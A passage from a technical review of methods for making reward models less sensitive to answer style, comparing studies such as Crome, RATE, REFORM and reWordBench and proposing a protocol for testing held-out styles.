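Srivastava and colleagues tried two other kinds of tie, in which both answers should score equally. For an aligned-content tie, a language model lists how the rejected answer differs in content from the chosen one, then rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping its original style. The rewritten answer is paired with the chosen one. For a paraphrase tie, a language model rewords an answer, and the two versions are paired.

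The table gives each variant's lead over RRM on RewardBench, in percentage points, for pairwise Gemma-2-9B models. It matches the bars in the published charts to the variants in legend order. All five variants include the edits to substance.

| Ties used | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | +3.5 | +0.3 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 |
| unrelated prompt | +5.4 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 |
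| paraphrase | +3.3 | +0.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 |
| aligned content | +3.4 | +0.6 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 |
| unrelated prompt and aligned content | +4.6 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 |

Srivastava and colleagues write that training with any kind of tie works better than training without ties. But on RewardBench, only the variants that use unrelated prompts are clearly better. Models trained with paraphrase or aligned-content ties have average scores within 0.2 points of the model trained without ties.

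Ties between two styles of the same answer may still work. The language model was instructed to keep the style when paraphrasing, so the paraphrase pairs contain little of the variation that a reward model would need to learn to ignore. The aligned-content ties do vary in style, but Srivastava and colleagues found that the rewritten answers did not fully match the content of the chosen ones. Labelling such a pair a tie teaches the reward model to overlook the remaining difference in substance, which may be why reasoning accuracy is 2.5 points lower than without ties. The experiment did not include the simplest style tie, an answer paired with the same text stripped of its headings and bullets.

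### Invariance to style, or more training on substance

The model trained without ties isolates the effect of the edited pairs. It averages about 86.0%, compared with 81.2% for the plain model and 87.8% for full Crome, so the edits to substance account for roughly 70% of the gain. Safety and reasoning scores are almost the same with and without the ties under unrelated prompts. Nearly all the benefit of those ties is on Chat-Hard, where the model without them scores about 64%, no better than the plain model.

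This resembles the worked example, in which substance pairs alone raise sensitivity to correctness and leave the style preference in place. But the gain on Chat-Hard could also come from the model learning to judge relevance. RewardBench takes many of the wrong answers in that category from similar but different instructions, so a model can rank them correctly by checking whether each answer addresses the prompt. RRM and the ties under unrelated prompts both train a model to make that check.

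Results on RewardBench 2 also point to relevance. In its Focus category, which tests whether a model prefers on-topic answers, the plain model scores 58.6%, RRM 75.2% and Crome 73.9%. Crome's edits seem to have improved more than relevance. Its factuality score is 65.3%, against 58.7% for the plain model and 55.8% for RRM, and its safety score is about nine points above RRM's. It does slightly worse than the plain model on mathematics (61.8% against 63.9%) and on following precise instructions (31.9% against 33.8%), so the added training on substance did not help with every kind of error.

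The best evidence for reduced style bias comes from RewardBench items in which the correct answer is shorter. When it is at least 100 tokens shorter, the plain model is right 63.5% of the time, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. Crome's accuracy stays nearly constant as the length difference grows, while the plain model's falls by almost two points. However, this subset probably includes many short refusals from the safety category, where Crome scores about ten points higher than the plain model. Reporting the subset without the safety items would show how much of the gain came from ignoring length.

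Srivastava and colleagues tested two other explanations for Crome's higher average. Crome used more data, but giving RRM 50% more pairs left its average at about 82.6%. The reward model might also have copied Gemini's judgement, but Gemini averaged 85.0% when it judged RewardBench directly, about three points below the Crome model. That rules out simple copying, but knowledge of safety could still have reached the reward model through Gemini's edits. On safety, Gemini scored 86.3%, the Crome model 87.0% and the plain model 77.5%.

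They also repeated the experiment with 20,000 prompts from the Skywork preference data. The plain model scored 88.7% on safety, compared with 75.5% when trained on the same amount of UltraFeedback. Switching the ordinary preference data therefore improved safety more than Crome's edits had. With Skywork data, Crome's lead over RRM on safety shrank to 1.2 points, which suggests that most of its earlier lead came from supplying safety examples that UltraFeedback lacked. Crome still led by 3.3 points on reasoning and 1.3 on Chat-Hard.

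## Writing the altered answers and checking them

Most of the added pairs described so far contain an edited answer, and a language model usually does the editing. The label on such a pair is correct only if the edit changes what the developer meant to change and nothing else, but language models often make other changes too.

### How edits go wrong

A rewriting model may correct an answer's content while changing its style. For example, if a developer asks it to add a heading and bullet points to "Higher, because the air is thinner," the wrong answer about boiling water, the model may also change "Higher" to "Lower." The formatted answer is still labeled as rejected, so the reward model learns to give a correct answer a lower score.

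In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o change one property, such as sentiment or length, of film reviews, forum answers and chat replies, and told it to change nothing else. In one printed sample, a chat assistant says it doesn't understand the term "task rabbit" and asks what the user means. GPT-4o, told only to make the reply more positive, replaced it with an explanation of the service. The score from ArmoRM, an open reward model, rose from 0.077 to 0.108, probably because the new reply answered the question. GPT-4o also corrected typos almost every time, unprompted. When the text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it, so the researchers had to add an instruction against this.

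Adding formatting can also add content. Two reasons rewritten as a list may become three, for example, so the check is for names, numbers or claims that the original lacks. Removing formatting can lose content. A language model asked to turn numbered steps into prose may merge two of them and drop what came between, which lowers the step count. A badly written program may run a code block into the surrounding text, so that the code no longer runs.

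Changing an answer's length often changes its style too. One forum answer in the *RATE* samples lists the advantages of solid-state drives in a single run-on line. When asked to lengthen it, GPT-4o also reformatted it as a bulleted list. Kim and colleagues deliberately convert answers to bullet points as one way of changing their length. The two answers in each resulting pair are equally long, but bullets may appear in only one of them, so the reward model also learns something about bullets from the labels.

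The rewriting model's own wording is the hardest fault to see in any single pair. If a developer uses GPT-4o to rewrite only the rejected answers, they all have its phrasing and clean spelling, and the reward model can lower its loss by penalising those features. The recipe of Bharadwaj and colleagues has this weakness, as do the length-fixed pairs of Kim and colleagues, in which the rewritten answer always loses to the original. In Crome, half of the edited answers win and half lose, so before any filtering the rewriting model's wording doesn't predict the label.

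### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

Reber and colleagues developed RATE to measure how strongly a reward model responds to one property of an answer. A rewrite that changes this property also contains corrected typos and other unrequested changes, so RATE compares two rewrites with each other instead of comparing one with the original. To measure the effect of formatting, a developer would have GPT-4o add formatting to a plain answer and then strip it again, and would compare the reward model's scores for the two rewrites.

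The scores in this table are invented.

| Version | Formatting | Spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | plain | typos | 2.0 |
| Rewrite | formatted | clean | 3.4 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | plain | clean | 2.6 |

The scores of the original and the first rewrite differ by 1.4 points, which combines the effects of formatting and clean spelling. The two rewrites differ only in formatting, and their scores are 0.8 points apart, so the remaining 0.6 points came from the spelling.

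In general, let the score be the sum of a part *s* that depends on the style and a part *g* that depends on the incidental features a rewrite may disturb. Call these features $e_0$ in the original, $e_1$ in the rewrite and $e_2$ in the rewrite of the rewrite. Then

$$\text{rewrite} - \text{original} = (s_{\text{formatted}} - s_{\text{plain}}) + \left(g(e_1) - g(e_0)\right)$$

$$\text{rewrite} - \text{rewrite of rewrite} = (s_{\text{formatted}} - s_{\text{plain}}) + \left(g(e_1) - g(e_2)\right)$$

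If both rewrites draw their incidental features from the same distribution, the last bracket averages to zero over many answers. The method assumes that the rewriting errors do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the property under study. Under these assumptions, Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average and that its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

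Researchers tested RATE, which compares two rewrites of an answer, by measuring how a film review's first letter affects its score. The effect should be almost zero. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3 gave one misspelled review a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers misspelled more words, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

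The correction matters for length too. The *RATE* samples include ArmoRM's scores for all three versions of eight forum answers. On average, the longer version scores 0.019 higher when one side is the original and 0.002 higher when both sides are rewrites. Eight answers are too few to settle the size of the effect, but the estimates for several reward models on full datasets are also much smaller than those from a simple comparison of long and short answers. Even a small preference for length can be much larger than people's, and when Bharadwaj and colleagues built their test pairs with a double rewrite, their reward models still chose the longer version far more often than people did. Reber and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of simple comparisons between long and short answers.

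RATE's first assumption is doubtful for formatting. Suppose that in the invented example GPT-4o adds a reason worth 0.5 points whenever it writes a list, and removes that reason whenever it removes the list. The two rewrites then differ by 1.3 points, 0.5 of which comes from content. If the version without the list keeps the extra reason, the 0.5 points cancel and the estimate is correct.

The cancellation also works only on average, which is enough to measure a reward model but not to train one. A developer can use the two rewrites as the formatted and plain versions in the training pairs, which removes the rewriting model's wording as a clue to the label. Each pair still needs a correct label, so the developer has to check the content.

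### Checks on the edits

If a question has a known result, a program can check correctness. It should check each answer before and after the edit, because the edit must not change whether the answer is right or wrong. For code, the edited answer should pass and fail the same unit tests as the original. An answer key covers only the final result, so checking against it will miss a reasoning step lost in the edit.

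Edited answers to open questions need a check on whether their meaning has changed. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether an edit had preserved the content, but they trained it on the same edits it was meant to check. They labelled an edit equivalent if the instruction was to preserve the content and different if the instruction was to change it. A summary that dropped a fact despite an instruction to preserve the content was therefore labelled equivalent. The classifier could score well by recognising which instruction had produced an edit, which may be why it rejected so few of them. Its input was also limited to 512 tokens for the prompt and both answers together, which cut off the ends of many long answers.

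Such a check should catch changes like one in the same study, where an instruction to swap figurative and literal wording produced an answer saying that a singer had retired, although the original said he was still active.

A more independent check would ask a different language model to list every claim that appears in only one version. The developer can test this checker by deleting one sentence from each of a hundred answers and counting how many deletions it reports.

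Counting each version's tokens can check length, and limiting the ratio between the two counts is stricter than using the length study's coarse bins. Counting headings, bold phrases and bullets in both versions will also show whether a length edit changed the layout.

Some faults will still get through, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite. They relied on reading samples and revising the instructions. Reading works better when the sample size is chosen to rule out a particular fault rate. If a reader finds no faults in 100 randomly chosen edits, the true fault rate could be as high as about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean edits. Reading takes far more effort than rewriting, which cost Reber and colleagues roughly $60 for 25,000 film reviews, each rewritten twice.

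To check for a pattern that distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, a developer can train a small classifier to guess whether an answer was chosen without seeing its prompt or the other answer in the pair. If each style wins as often as it loses, the classifier should do little better than chance. If it does much better, the rewriting model's wording is a likely cause, and the developer can put every version through that model, including those that need no change.

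### Choosing which pairs to keep

A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect on training. Crome therefore trains a baseline reward model on the original preference data and keeps only the added pairs that this baseline ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. The preference-flip test of Kim and colleagues also filters based on a reward model's mistakes.

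The drawback is that a reward model may disagree with a label because the label is wrong. Let *e* be the share of edited pairs with a wrong label and *p* the share of pairs in which the baseline prefers the answer that is really better. If the filter keeps only the pairs where the baseline disagrees with the label, the share of wrong labels among them is

$$\frac{e\,p}{e\,p + (1-e)(1-p)}$$

If 5% of labels are wrong and the baseline is right 80% of the time, wrong labels account for 17% of the pairs the baseline appears to get wrong. If the baseline is right only 42% of the time, as the Gemma 2 9B model was on RM-Bench Hard, they account for about 4%. The filter is therefore fairly safe for pairs in which style favours the wrong answer, because most of the baseline's apparent mistakes there are real. It is riskier for pairs that differ in substance but match in style, and the developer should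 check those labels before filtering.

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a four-step method that searches for answers the reward model misjudges.

1. Train a reward model on the original pairs and pick out the 5% with the lowest loss, which earlier work found to have the most influence on training.
2. For each of these prompts, have a language model trained on the same preferences write a new good answer that the reward model scores low. At each word or piece of a word, the method takes the five most likely continuations and picks the one that gives the text so far the lowest score, with an adjustment to keep the text readable. For bad answers that score high, a language model trained on reversed labels does the writing, and the method picks the highest score.
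3. Keep a new good answer only if it scores below the original rejected one, and a new bad answer only if it scores above the original chosen one.
4. Add these pairs, labelled correctly, to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.

The method needs no list of styles because the reward model's errors guide the search. As printed, the formula for the low-scoring search favours unlikely words unless its readability weight is negative, so it is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

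Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM with Mistral 7B on two datasets about harmful requests, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data (42,537 training pairs) and PKU BeaverTails (75,077). Llama 3 70B altered the test answers by padding them or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the REFORM models' accuracy less than the original models', though capitalisation was a slight exception. On unaltered test pairs, the REFORM models were less accurate than the originals, at 62.69% compared with 63.28% on the Anthropic data and 67.01% compared with 68.75% on BeaverTails. Each test had only 512 pairs, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

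The labels are the weak point. When a user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution, the search found a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals. The reward model scored it −1.21, well below the 2.08 it gave an answer that helps with the attack. Preferring the refusal is clearly right. When another user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank, the search found a garbled refusal. It is harder to defend training the reward model to prefer this refusal to the original rejected answer, which suggests cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini rate how well the new answers kept the harmfulness level of the originals, but they used the ratings to evaluate the search. They added the answers that had fooled the reward model to the training set without a further check, although they suggest that people could label them. The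 printed examples also contain misspellings, stray capitals and padding, so the robustness tests were similar to the training pairs.

### Changing the rewriting model

Srivastava and colleagues repeated their Crome experiment with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemma 3 named the quality attributes and wrote the edits. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent for pairwise reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM borrows answers from other prompts and uses no rewriting model.

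| Category | RRM | Crome with Gemma 3 | Crome with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 82.53 | 85.15 | 87.84 |
| Chat | 96.93 | 97.21 | 97.54 |
| Chat-Hard | 72.04 | 68.75 | 72.30 |
| Safety | 73.78 | 83.51 | 87.14 |
| Reasoning | 87.36 | 91.13 | 94.39 |

With the weaker rewriting model, Gemma, Crome still beats RRM by 2.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that Crome's strength goes beyond the knowledge of the language model behind it. But the lead comes largely from the safety category. Over the other three categories, Crome averages 85.7% with Gemma's edits and RRM averages 85.4%. With Gemini's edits, Crome leads by almost three points on the same three.

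Replacing Gemini with Gemma lowered the Chat-Hard, safety and reasoning scores by 3.3 to 3.6 points each, much more than the variation between training runs. The quality of the rewriting model therefore matters, but the experiment can't show whether Gemma chose worse attributes, made worse edits or knew less about the subjects. A developer could separate these causes by having Gemma make the edits for attributes Gemini had named.

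### How many pairs to add, and how to mix them in

The studies differ greatly in how many edited pairs they used and in whether the original data stayed in the training set.

| Study | Edited pairs | Original data in the same training | General accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | 500 to 1,000 per style | none, or 250 natural pairs | about the same (RewardBench) |
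| Kim and colleagues, full fine-tuning | 412,286 | none | 48.6% to 50.6% (RewardBench) |
| Pathmanathan and Huang, added pairs only | variants of 5% of the data | none | 68.75% to 51.51% (BeaverTails) |
| Pathmanathan and Huang, retrained | variants of 5% of the data | all | 68.75% to 67.01% (BeaverTails) |
| Srivastava and colleagues | about 2.5 times the original data | all | 81.2% to 87.8% (RewardBench) |

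The two REFORM rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same added pairs and differ only in training. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the added pairs alone lowered accuracy by 17 points, to near chance. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's internal representations barely helped, with accuracy at 52.32%. Retraining on the original and added pairs together lowered accuracy by less than two points. One possible reason is that many of the added pairs had a garbled answer marked as the better one, so the model could fit them by preferring garbled text. Including the original pairs would prevent that.

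Bharadwaj and colleagues left out the original data without hurting their models in this way, perhaps because their edits were milder. Retraining with the original data is still safer when a developer has the resources.

There is less evidence on how many pairs to use. Pathmanathan and Huang fixed the share at 5%, and Kim and colleagues used whichever pairs their flip test selected. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that 500 length pairs pooled with pairs for other styles worked about as well as 1,000 length pairs alone, and DynaCF performed worse as its stripped pairs were given more weight. Neither result suggests that more pairs of the same kind are always better, and in the two-coefficient example, adding too many reversed the style preference.

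The right number of pairs differs between datasets, so a developer can start with a few hundred per style, double the number several times, and retrain the reward model at each size, measuring its sensitivity to substance and its style preference. Sensitivity to substance should hold steady or rise, and the style preference should move towards the one people show.

The test pairs must come from prompts that the training set doesn't contain. Kim and colleagues shuffled their edited pairs and held out 5% for validation, but each source pair had about 17 variants, so nearly every validation pair had other variants of its source pair in the training set. They also used the validation loss to decide when to stop training, and a model could keep lowering that loss by memorising the source answers. Splitting the data by prompt before making any edits avoids this problem.

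## Whether the gains extend to styles absent from the added pairs

Splitting the data by prompt shows whether a reward model has memorised its training answers, but not how it scores a style absent from the added pairs. A developer might make pairs for lists and bold type, and the language model trained on the rewards might then start filling its answers with emojis. Those pairs contain no information about emojis, so any protection has to come from features that the reward model shares between styles.

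### What counts as a held-out test

A clean test needs two reward models trained on the same preference data, one with added counterfactual pairs for a few styles and the other with the same number of extra ordinary pairs. The second model is needed because extra ordinary pairs produced most of the gain in the experiment by He and colleagues. Both models then rank answers to new prompts where a style absent from the counterfactual pairs favours the wrong answer. The gain transfers if the model trained with counterfactual pairs does better on that style.

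Most of the experiments described so far tested the same styles they trained on. Two come closer to testing styles absent from the training pairs. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model on paraphrases and tested it on many other kinds of change. Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome, whose pairs start from quality attributes instead of styles, on their own copy of the same benchmark.

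| Study | What the added pairs vary | What the test varies | Held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | five styles, singly or three together | the same styles | no |
| Kim and colleagues | length and content | length, plus general benchmarks | no |
| Liu and colleagues (*DynaCF*) | Markdown, filler, length | Markdown and length, plus general benchmarks | no |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | whatever fooled the model, often typos and stray capitals | padding, typos, capitals, repetition | partly |
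| Wu and colleagues | paraphrases | paraphrases and 27 other changes | yes, but few are styles |
| Srivastava and colleagues | quality attributes chosen for each prompt | 23 changes | mostly, but few are styles |

### Training on paraphrases and testing on other changes

reWordBench takes items from RewardBench and alters them in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes follow fixed templates, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks, putting spaces around punctuation, appending a random Twitter handle or encoding the prompt in a letter-shift cipher. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases, and text translated into Spanish and back. The rest apply only to code, mathematics or safety prompts. For example, one adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one.

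Wu and colleagues tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench, and accuracy fell substantially across models and changes to the items. Seven of the models score each answer. The most accurate of these seven on the unaltered items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

Most of the changes apply to both answers in a pair, so the benchmark is a weak test of style preference. If a model adds a fixed bonus for quotation marks, both answers get the bonus and their ranking stays the same. A reward model with a strong preference for lists could pass nearly all of these tests. The tests mainly measure whether a model's judgement is stable when the text looks unfamiliar.

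The format swap is the clearest exception. In RewardBench's mathematics items, a box always marks the result in the correct answer, and an "# Answer" heading always marks the result in the wrong one. The swap reverses this, as a Hard pair would, and accuracy on these items could fall from above 95% to 73%.

For their training experiment, Wu and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a set of conversations with human ratings. Llama 3 70B paraphrased each answer, and the reward model minimised

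$$\left(r(x,y)-s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the model's score, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answer, $s$ its human rating and $\tilde y$ the paraphrase. The second term treats the answer and its paraphrase as a tie. They set α to 10, so a gap of 0.3 between the two scores costs as much as missing the human rating by 0.95.

The table shows ranking accuracy in percent for the standard model and for the model with the paraphrase penalty. The last two columns give the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on paraphrased items and on all other changes.

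| Category | Original items | Altered items | Drop, paraphrases | Drop, other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 to 90.5 | 78.3 to 82.6 | 5.0 to 1.4 | 15.9 to 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 to 66.4 | 54.1 to 57.7 | 6.6 to 6.4 | 17.1 to 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 to 78.9 | 75.3 to 73.1 | 11.8 to 3.9 | 9.1 to 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 to 84.9 | 65.9 to 69.1 | 4.9 to 5.5 | 21.9 to 16.6 |

After training on the added pairs, the model lost less accuracy to kinds of changes it had never trained on, with the drop shrinking in every category and by about half on Chat and Chat Hard. The smaller drops overstate this generalisation, which Wu and colleagues call remarkable, because accuracy on the original items also fell in all four categories. On Chat Hard the drop narrowed by 7.9 points, of which 4.2 came from lower accuracy on the original items and only 3.6 from higher accuracy on the altered ones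 (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). On Safety, accuracy fell on both the original and the altered items.

Accuracy on the altered items is the better measure. It rose by 3.2 to 4.3 points in three categories and fell by 2.2 points in Safety, which HelpSteer2 doesn't specifically cover. Part of the gain came from having more data. When Wu and colleagues added the paraphrases as extra rated answers, without the penalty, accuracy on the altered items rose by 2.5 points on Chat and by about a point or less on Chat Hard and Reasoning.

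On Chat Hard and Reasoning, the penalty barely changed the drop on paraphrases but reduced the drop on other changes by 8.2 and 5.3 points, respectively. If the model had learned to ignore rewording and then generalized to other changes, I would expect the drop on paraphrases to shrink too. The penalty may instead make scores less sensitive to surface detail of any kind. The paraphrase column also depends on a single change, so noise could hide a small gain.

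### Crome's lead on reWordBench

The main positive evidence for transfer comes from Srivastava and colleagues. Their pairwise Crome model, built on Gemma-2-9B, beat RRM on 21 of 23 changes and by 9.1 points on average. That was the largest lead in six comparisons. In the other five, which used smaller starting models, Bradley-Terry versions or both, Crome led by at least 3.0 points on average. The Bradley-Terry model on Gemma-2-9B led by 5.2 points but did worse than RRM on seven of the changes. Even the best model's lead falls to 8.0 points (72.7% for Crome and 64.7% for RRM) in averages that appear to cover three training runs.

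Wu and colleagues had not released the benchmark, so Srivastava and colleagues wrote to them and then rebuilt it from the published description. The rebuilt version used OpenAI models to paraphrase, translate and transcribe, while the original used Llama 3 and older translation and speech tools. Scores on the rebuilt benchmark are therefore comparable with each other but not with those in the table above.

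The average lead of 9.1 points depends heavily on a few changes. The next table groups the 23 leads, matching the bars in the published chart to their labels in order. The last column shows each group's contribution to the average.

| Kind of change | Number | Crome's average lead over RRM | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 4 | +32.7 | +5.7 |
| Answer format swapped in mathematics | 1 | +24.5 | +1.1 |
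| Wording, spelling, spacing and added text | 14 | +5.7 | +3.4 |
| Changes to Python code | 4 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

More than half of Crome's lead comes from jailbreak prompts, which try to get a language model to comply with harmful requests. The benchmark uses them to test whether the reward model still prefers the refusal. Crome's edited pairs supplied safety examples that the original UltraFeedback data lacked. This robustness is useful, but it has little to do with formatting.

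On the 14 changes to wording, spelling, spacing and added text, Crome's lead of 5.7 points is almost the same as its 5.3-point lead on unaltered RewardBench. Crome was more accurate to begin with, and these changes left the difference about where it was. The published drop from RewardBench to reWordBench gives a similar impression, at 19.78% for Crome, 21.54% for RRM and 21.75% for the plain reward model. Crome holds up better than RRM, but by less than two points. (The average scores listed elsewhere in the paper imply larger differences, with drops of about 17%, 22% and 26%, so the result depends on the method of averaging.)

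The format swap is better evidence for transfer. Crome led RRM on it in all six comparisons, by 13.7 to 24.6 points. On unaltered reasoning items, which include code as well as mathematics, Crome led by only 1.4 to 10.0 points. If Crome were just better at mathematics, the two leads should be closer. This difference suggests that Crome relies less than RRM on the boxed answer, although none of its added pairs were made to target boxes. The evidence covers only one formatting cue in one subject, and Crome's pairs did not avoid style entirely, since Gemini sometimes picked format or conciseness as a quality attribute.

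Results on the code changes can vary widely between base models. One change appends the wrong program to the correct one and the correct program to the wrong one. The added lines never run, because every program already ends in a return statement. On this change, pairwise Crome scored 31.1 points below RRM with Gemma-2-9B but 19.8 points above it with Qwen2.5-7B.

Better ordinary data raised reWordBench scores more than Crome's pairs did. When Srivastava and colleagues trained on 20,000 Skywork prompts instead of UltraFeedback, the plain reward model's score rose from 60.0% to 76.4%. RRM scored 79.7% and Crome 81.6%, so Crome's lead over RRM shrank to 1.9 points. The amount of training data mattered much less. RRM stayed at about 64.5% with 50% more data, and Crome scored about 73.7% with a third less data, slightly above the 73.1% it reached with the full set.

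An ordinary validation set would not have shown the difference between the methods. The plain model, RRM and Crome scored 74.6%, 75.2% and 74.0% on unseen UltraFeedback pairs, but 60.0%, 64.7% and 72.7% on reWordBench.

The ranking of the tie variants also reverses between the two benchmarks. The table gives each variant's lead over RRM in percentage points, again with the bars read in legend order.

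| Ties used with Crome's edited pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| none | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| unrelated prompt (standard Crome) | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| paraphrase | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| aligned content | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| unrelated prompt and aligned content | +4.6 | +11.3 |

On reWordBench, the aligned-content ties, which pair two answers with roughly the same content in different styles, did best. The ties under unrelated prompts, which helped most on RewardBench, did slightly worse than no ties. The success of the aligned-content ties is encouraging because, of all the variants, they come closest to teaching directly that style should not matter. A developer who judged the variants on RewardBench alone would have dropped the aligned-content ties.

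### Reasons for doubt from text classification

Training on counterfactual edits comes from text classification, where researchers have studied generalisation for longer. For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little as possible. "The plot is clever and I was gripped" might become "The plot is clumsy and I was bored." A classifier trained on both versions cannot use the word "plot" to predict sentiment, so it has to learn the words that express the opinion.

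*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) explains why this works less well than hoped. First, the classifier can learn to ignore useful features that the editors leave unchanged. If editors only replace adjectives, a phrase such as "I walked out halfway" stays in both versions of a review, once with a negative label and once with a positive one. The classifier then learns that the phrase is uninformative, although it is a good sign of a bad film. Second, the edits can strengthen a misleading correlation. If editors usually reverse a positive review by inserting "not", the classifier may treat "not" as a sign of a negative review wherever it appears. Joshi and He conclude that too little variety in the edits limits how well the training generalises.

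In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) tried to add variety by abandoning minimal edits. Their method extracts the things a sentence mentions, such as a film's plot devices. A language model trained only on text of the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that must mention the same things. They added these sentences to 8,173 training sentences from film reviews and trained classifiers with 30 different random seeds. The table shows accuracy in percent. The second column is for film reviews that experts had edited to reverse the sentiment, and the others are for different kinds of text.

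| Added training data | Edited film reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.9 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| minimal edits by people | 95.2 | 81.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| automatic antonym swaps | 89.7 | 77.1 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| freer rewrites (NeuroCounterfactuals) | 90.9 | 78.8 | 94.5 | 92.2 |

Training on minimal human edits raised accuracy by 8.4 points on test reviews edited in the same way, but by only 3.3 points on Twitter and 1.6 on Amazon, and it lowered accuracy on Yelp by 0.8. The freer rewrites beat the automatic swaps by 1.7 points on Twitter and 1.4 on Amazon. The improvement outside film reviews is small, and testing only on the kind of edit used in training would greatly overstate it.

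Howard and colleagues also increased the number of rewritten sentences from 4,732 to 7,489. Accuracy on the edited film reviews kept rising, while accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off. The best rewrites changed more than a minimal edit would but were still constrained. Rewrites closer to the original generalised somewhat better than looser ones, and sentences written without any required content did worse than both. Only about half of a sample of 50 rewrites from the main variant had reversed the sentiment, but adding that variant's rewrites still helped.

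Several of these lessons apply to reward models. Kim and colleagues' model improved on factuality but fell to chance on mathematics, which looks like an example of Joshi and He's first problem. If most edits that make an answer worse are of a few kinds, the reward model may stop detecting other errors. Crome chooses five attributes for each prompt, so its edits are more varied than a fixed list. Its reWordBench score did not improve with more data, much as accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off.

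Other parts of the comparison don't carry over. In the film reviews, the editors changed what determines the label and left the rest alone, as in Crome's substance pairs. Style pairs instead change a feature that should not matter and keep the label. They are also likely to fail differently, since a style that nobody edits keeps the weight it had, or gains weight as in the earlier emoji example. A sentiment classifier also labels one text at a time, whereas a reward model trains on differences between two answers, so anything the answers share drops out of the loss.

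The tasks also differ in difficulty. Howard and colleagues' classifiers only had to separate positive from negative, and they were right about 90% of the time before any augmentation. Some reward models score close to chance on code even when the styles match, so variety in the edits may matter more for them. But a reward model usually starts from a much larger language model, which may already have general representations of "formatted" or "wrong" that a few pairs could bring out.

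### Training on several styles at once

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not run a held-out test, but their joint model, trained on length, jargon and vagueness pairs together, came close to one. It reduced miscalibration by 3.6 points on length, 15.1 on jargon and 17.9 on vagueness, compared with 3.4, 17.0 and 22.7 points for models trained on one style each. The three kinds of pair interfered little with each other, though vagueness lost some of its gain, perhaps because it had half as many pairs.

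The paper does not report how the joint model treated lists and flattery, the two styles left out of its training. The five single-style models and five sets of test pairs give 25 combinations, but the paper reports only the five in which the training and test styles match. It does not show, for example, how the model trained on jargon treated length. The other 20 combinations would need no new training, only scores from the existing models on about 100 pairs per style.

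Such a table would need careful reading because the rewrites overlap. In the paper's example, the jargon version of a sentence about exercise is longer than the plain one, so a model that learns to resist jargon may also learn to resist length directly. A weaker preference for length would then not be evidence of transfer to a style absent from the pairs. Comparing test pairs of matched length would separate the effect of jargon from that of length.

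Srivastava and colleagues trained a model that could have been used for another such test. As a control for Crome, they built pairs around five fixed attributes that are often spurious: emojis, length, formatting, fluency and the choice between active and passive voice. The resulting model did clearly worse than Crome on RewardBench, and they used this to argue for editing quality attributes instead of styles. But RewardBench doesn't separate its items by style, so the result cannot show whether training on five styles helped with a sixth.

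### A protocol for held-out styles

A developer can test directly whether the gains extend to styles absent from the added pairs, using a set of answers whose correctness is known and six styles: lists, bold type, headings, tables, emojis and length.

1. Collect prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or coding tasks with unit tests. For each prompt, keep a correct and an incorrect answer in plain prose, then divide the prompts into training and test sets.
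2. Make a version of every answer in each style. A program can add bold type, headings and emojis. A language model has to write the tables, lists and longer versions, which then need the checks for changed content described earlier.
3. Build separate Easy, Normal and Hard test sets for each style, with the style on the correct answer only, on both answers or neither, and on the wrong answer only.
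4. Train one reward model on the original preference data plus pairs for lists and bold type only, and test it on headings, tables, emojis and length.
5. Train six more models, each with pairs for five of the styles, and test each on the style left out.

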